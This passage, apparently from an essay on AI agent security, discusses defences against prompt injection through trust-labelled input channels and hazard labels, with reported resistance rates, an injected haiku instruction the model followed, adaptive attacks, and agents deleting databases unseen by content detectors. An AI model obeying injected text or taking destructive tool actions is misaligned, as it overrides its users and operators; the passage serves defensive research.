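Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 possible combinations of inputs up to a certain size and found none in which a less trusted text could change the task or authorise an action. A further proof extends this result to longer chains. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model behaves, but it assumes that the operator and the code that assigns channels are sound.

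Whether injected commands affect the answer itself depends on the model, so Shkolnikov could only measure how often the model resisted them. On new test cases, an unmodified Gemma 4 model resisted 27% of injections without the system and 94% with it. When another model adapted its attacks to the defence, the rate was 87%. That figure is based on 30 scenarios for each kind of attacker, and the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 95%. In one failure, the model followed an injected instruction to write a haiku about two characters instead of summarising their relationship, but this led to no outside action.

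The reported drop in ordinary tasks completed is about 4%, from 23 of 30 without the defence to 22 with it. A difference of one task is too small to establish how much the defence affects ordinary work.

The design also helps the model use weaker sources without giving them too much weight. When a relevant fact appeared only on the web, the model credited it to a web source in 23 of 25 cases with the system and never without it.

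But a harmful fact from a trusted source can pass through. The instructions for cleaning documents tell the model to remove commands and keep every genuine fact. If a user asks for a summary of the furnace manual from the previous section, by these instructions the system should keep the steps for bypassing the safety cut-off, because they contain no injected command and the manual does come from the manufacturer. An unauthorised change to the operator's prompt, like the one xAI reported for Grok, would be worse, because it would arrive on the most trusted channel.

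Shkolnikov suggests that a content filter could lower a text's trust level but never raise it. This is safer than an option that Costa and colleagues mention, in which a system marks a document as trusted after a prompt-injection classifier clears it. But lowering the manual's level wouldn't be enough to keep the bypass steps out of the answer, because less trusted texts may inform the answer too. The system needs a separate hazard label that can keep those steps out without marking the manual as unreliable.

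### Who assigns the hazard label

Software can often infer a source label. A mail server can authenticate a sender's address, and a browser has the address of the site it opened. Software has no comparable way to infer a hazard label, so somebody has to define hazard and then train or pay someone to recognise it.

Maini and colleagues started with 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled. O'Brien and colleagues combined expert labels for biology documents with a language model's labels for general text. Either approach can pass on the labellers' blind spots.

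A single hazard score may not be enough for an agent. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found that harmful content and unsafe tool use corresponded to almost unrelated patterns of internal activity in the two models it examined. A detector trained on one could therefore miss the other. Deleting a customer database, for example, may involve no offensive or dangerous text.

In Seip and colleagues' system, the model that decides which parts of a page to trust receives the page's structure but not most of its text, so the hidden text can't influence the decision. This could help keep the two labels independent. A hazard scorer could similarly be given the text without the publisher's name.

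### When the hazard depends on the request

A score stored with a document can't account for every request, as the fire-safety page and the bomb threat showed. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes separate labels for harmful intent and harmful content, each applied to a whole conversation. If only the intent label is positive, someone asked for something harmful and the model refused. If only the content label is positive, harmful material appeared during an innocent task, perhaps from a retrieved page or a tool.

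This would help a developer find out what went wrong, but the final label depends on the whole conversation, so a system can't store it in advance. A practical system would keep a general hazard score with each document and check again once a request arrives. An agent would also have to pass the original request along with each smaller step.

A developer can't check this way during pretraining because future requests are unknown. The training score has to cover likely uses of the finished model, and people with different ideas about those uses will score the same paper differently.

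### Labels that disappear into the weights

An agent can keep a label attached to a variable for as long as it uses the variable. A developer can't do the same for documents in training, because each document slightly changes parameters that millions of other documents also change. When the model later explains how to do something dangerous, neither the model nor its developer can usually identify which documents it learned that from.

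Maini and colleagues' warning tag partly survives training because the model learns to predict it, but the prediction is an estimate of hazard and can be wrong. Similarly, a model trained with web addresses can imitate Wikipedia but can't show that a sentence came from there.

An external record can still show which models trained on a poisoned dataset or learned from a flawed teacher model. Removing the effect is harder and may require retraining without the affected material. Developers can therefore act on a hazard label most reliably before training, although that is when they know least about how people will use the model.

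### Computing costs and false alarms

A rough calculation shows when hazard scoring is affordable. Processing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of a model's parameters, and training on it takes about six. If the scoring model has *S* parameters and the new model has *N*, scoring all the text costs about

2*S* / 6*N* = *S* / 3*N*

of the computing needed to train on it once. A scorer with 7 billion parameters, the size of the larger of Maini and colleagues' two classifiers, would use about 1.4 times as much computing as training their 1.7-billion-parameter model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same scorer would add only about 3%. The word search that O'Brien and colleagues ran first avoided most of this cost, and their complete filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

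Labels require extra computation each time an agent runs. Shkolnikov's system makes two to four model calls for each answer, depending on how many kinds of source are involved, and FIDES needs extra turns to query the quarantined model.

False alarms may matter more than computing. Suppose an agent needs ten harmless items for a task, and its source check wrongly stops 5% of such items. At least one false alarm will interrupt

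1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

of tasks. If a hazard check wrongly stops another 3%, independently of the source check, the figure rises to

1 − (0.95 × 0.97)¹⁰ ≈ 56%.

These error rates are invented, but the calculation shows why it matters where a system applies each check. If only two of the ten items will go into something the agent publishes or acts on, the system can limit the hazard check to those two, and the share of interrupted tasks falls to about 44%. The system could keep the hazard scores for the other eight in case a later task uses them differently.
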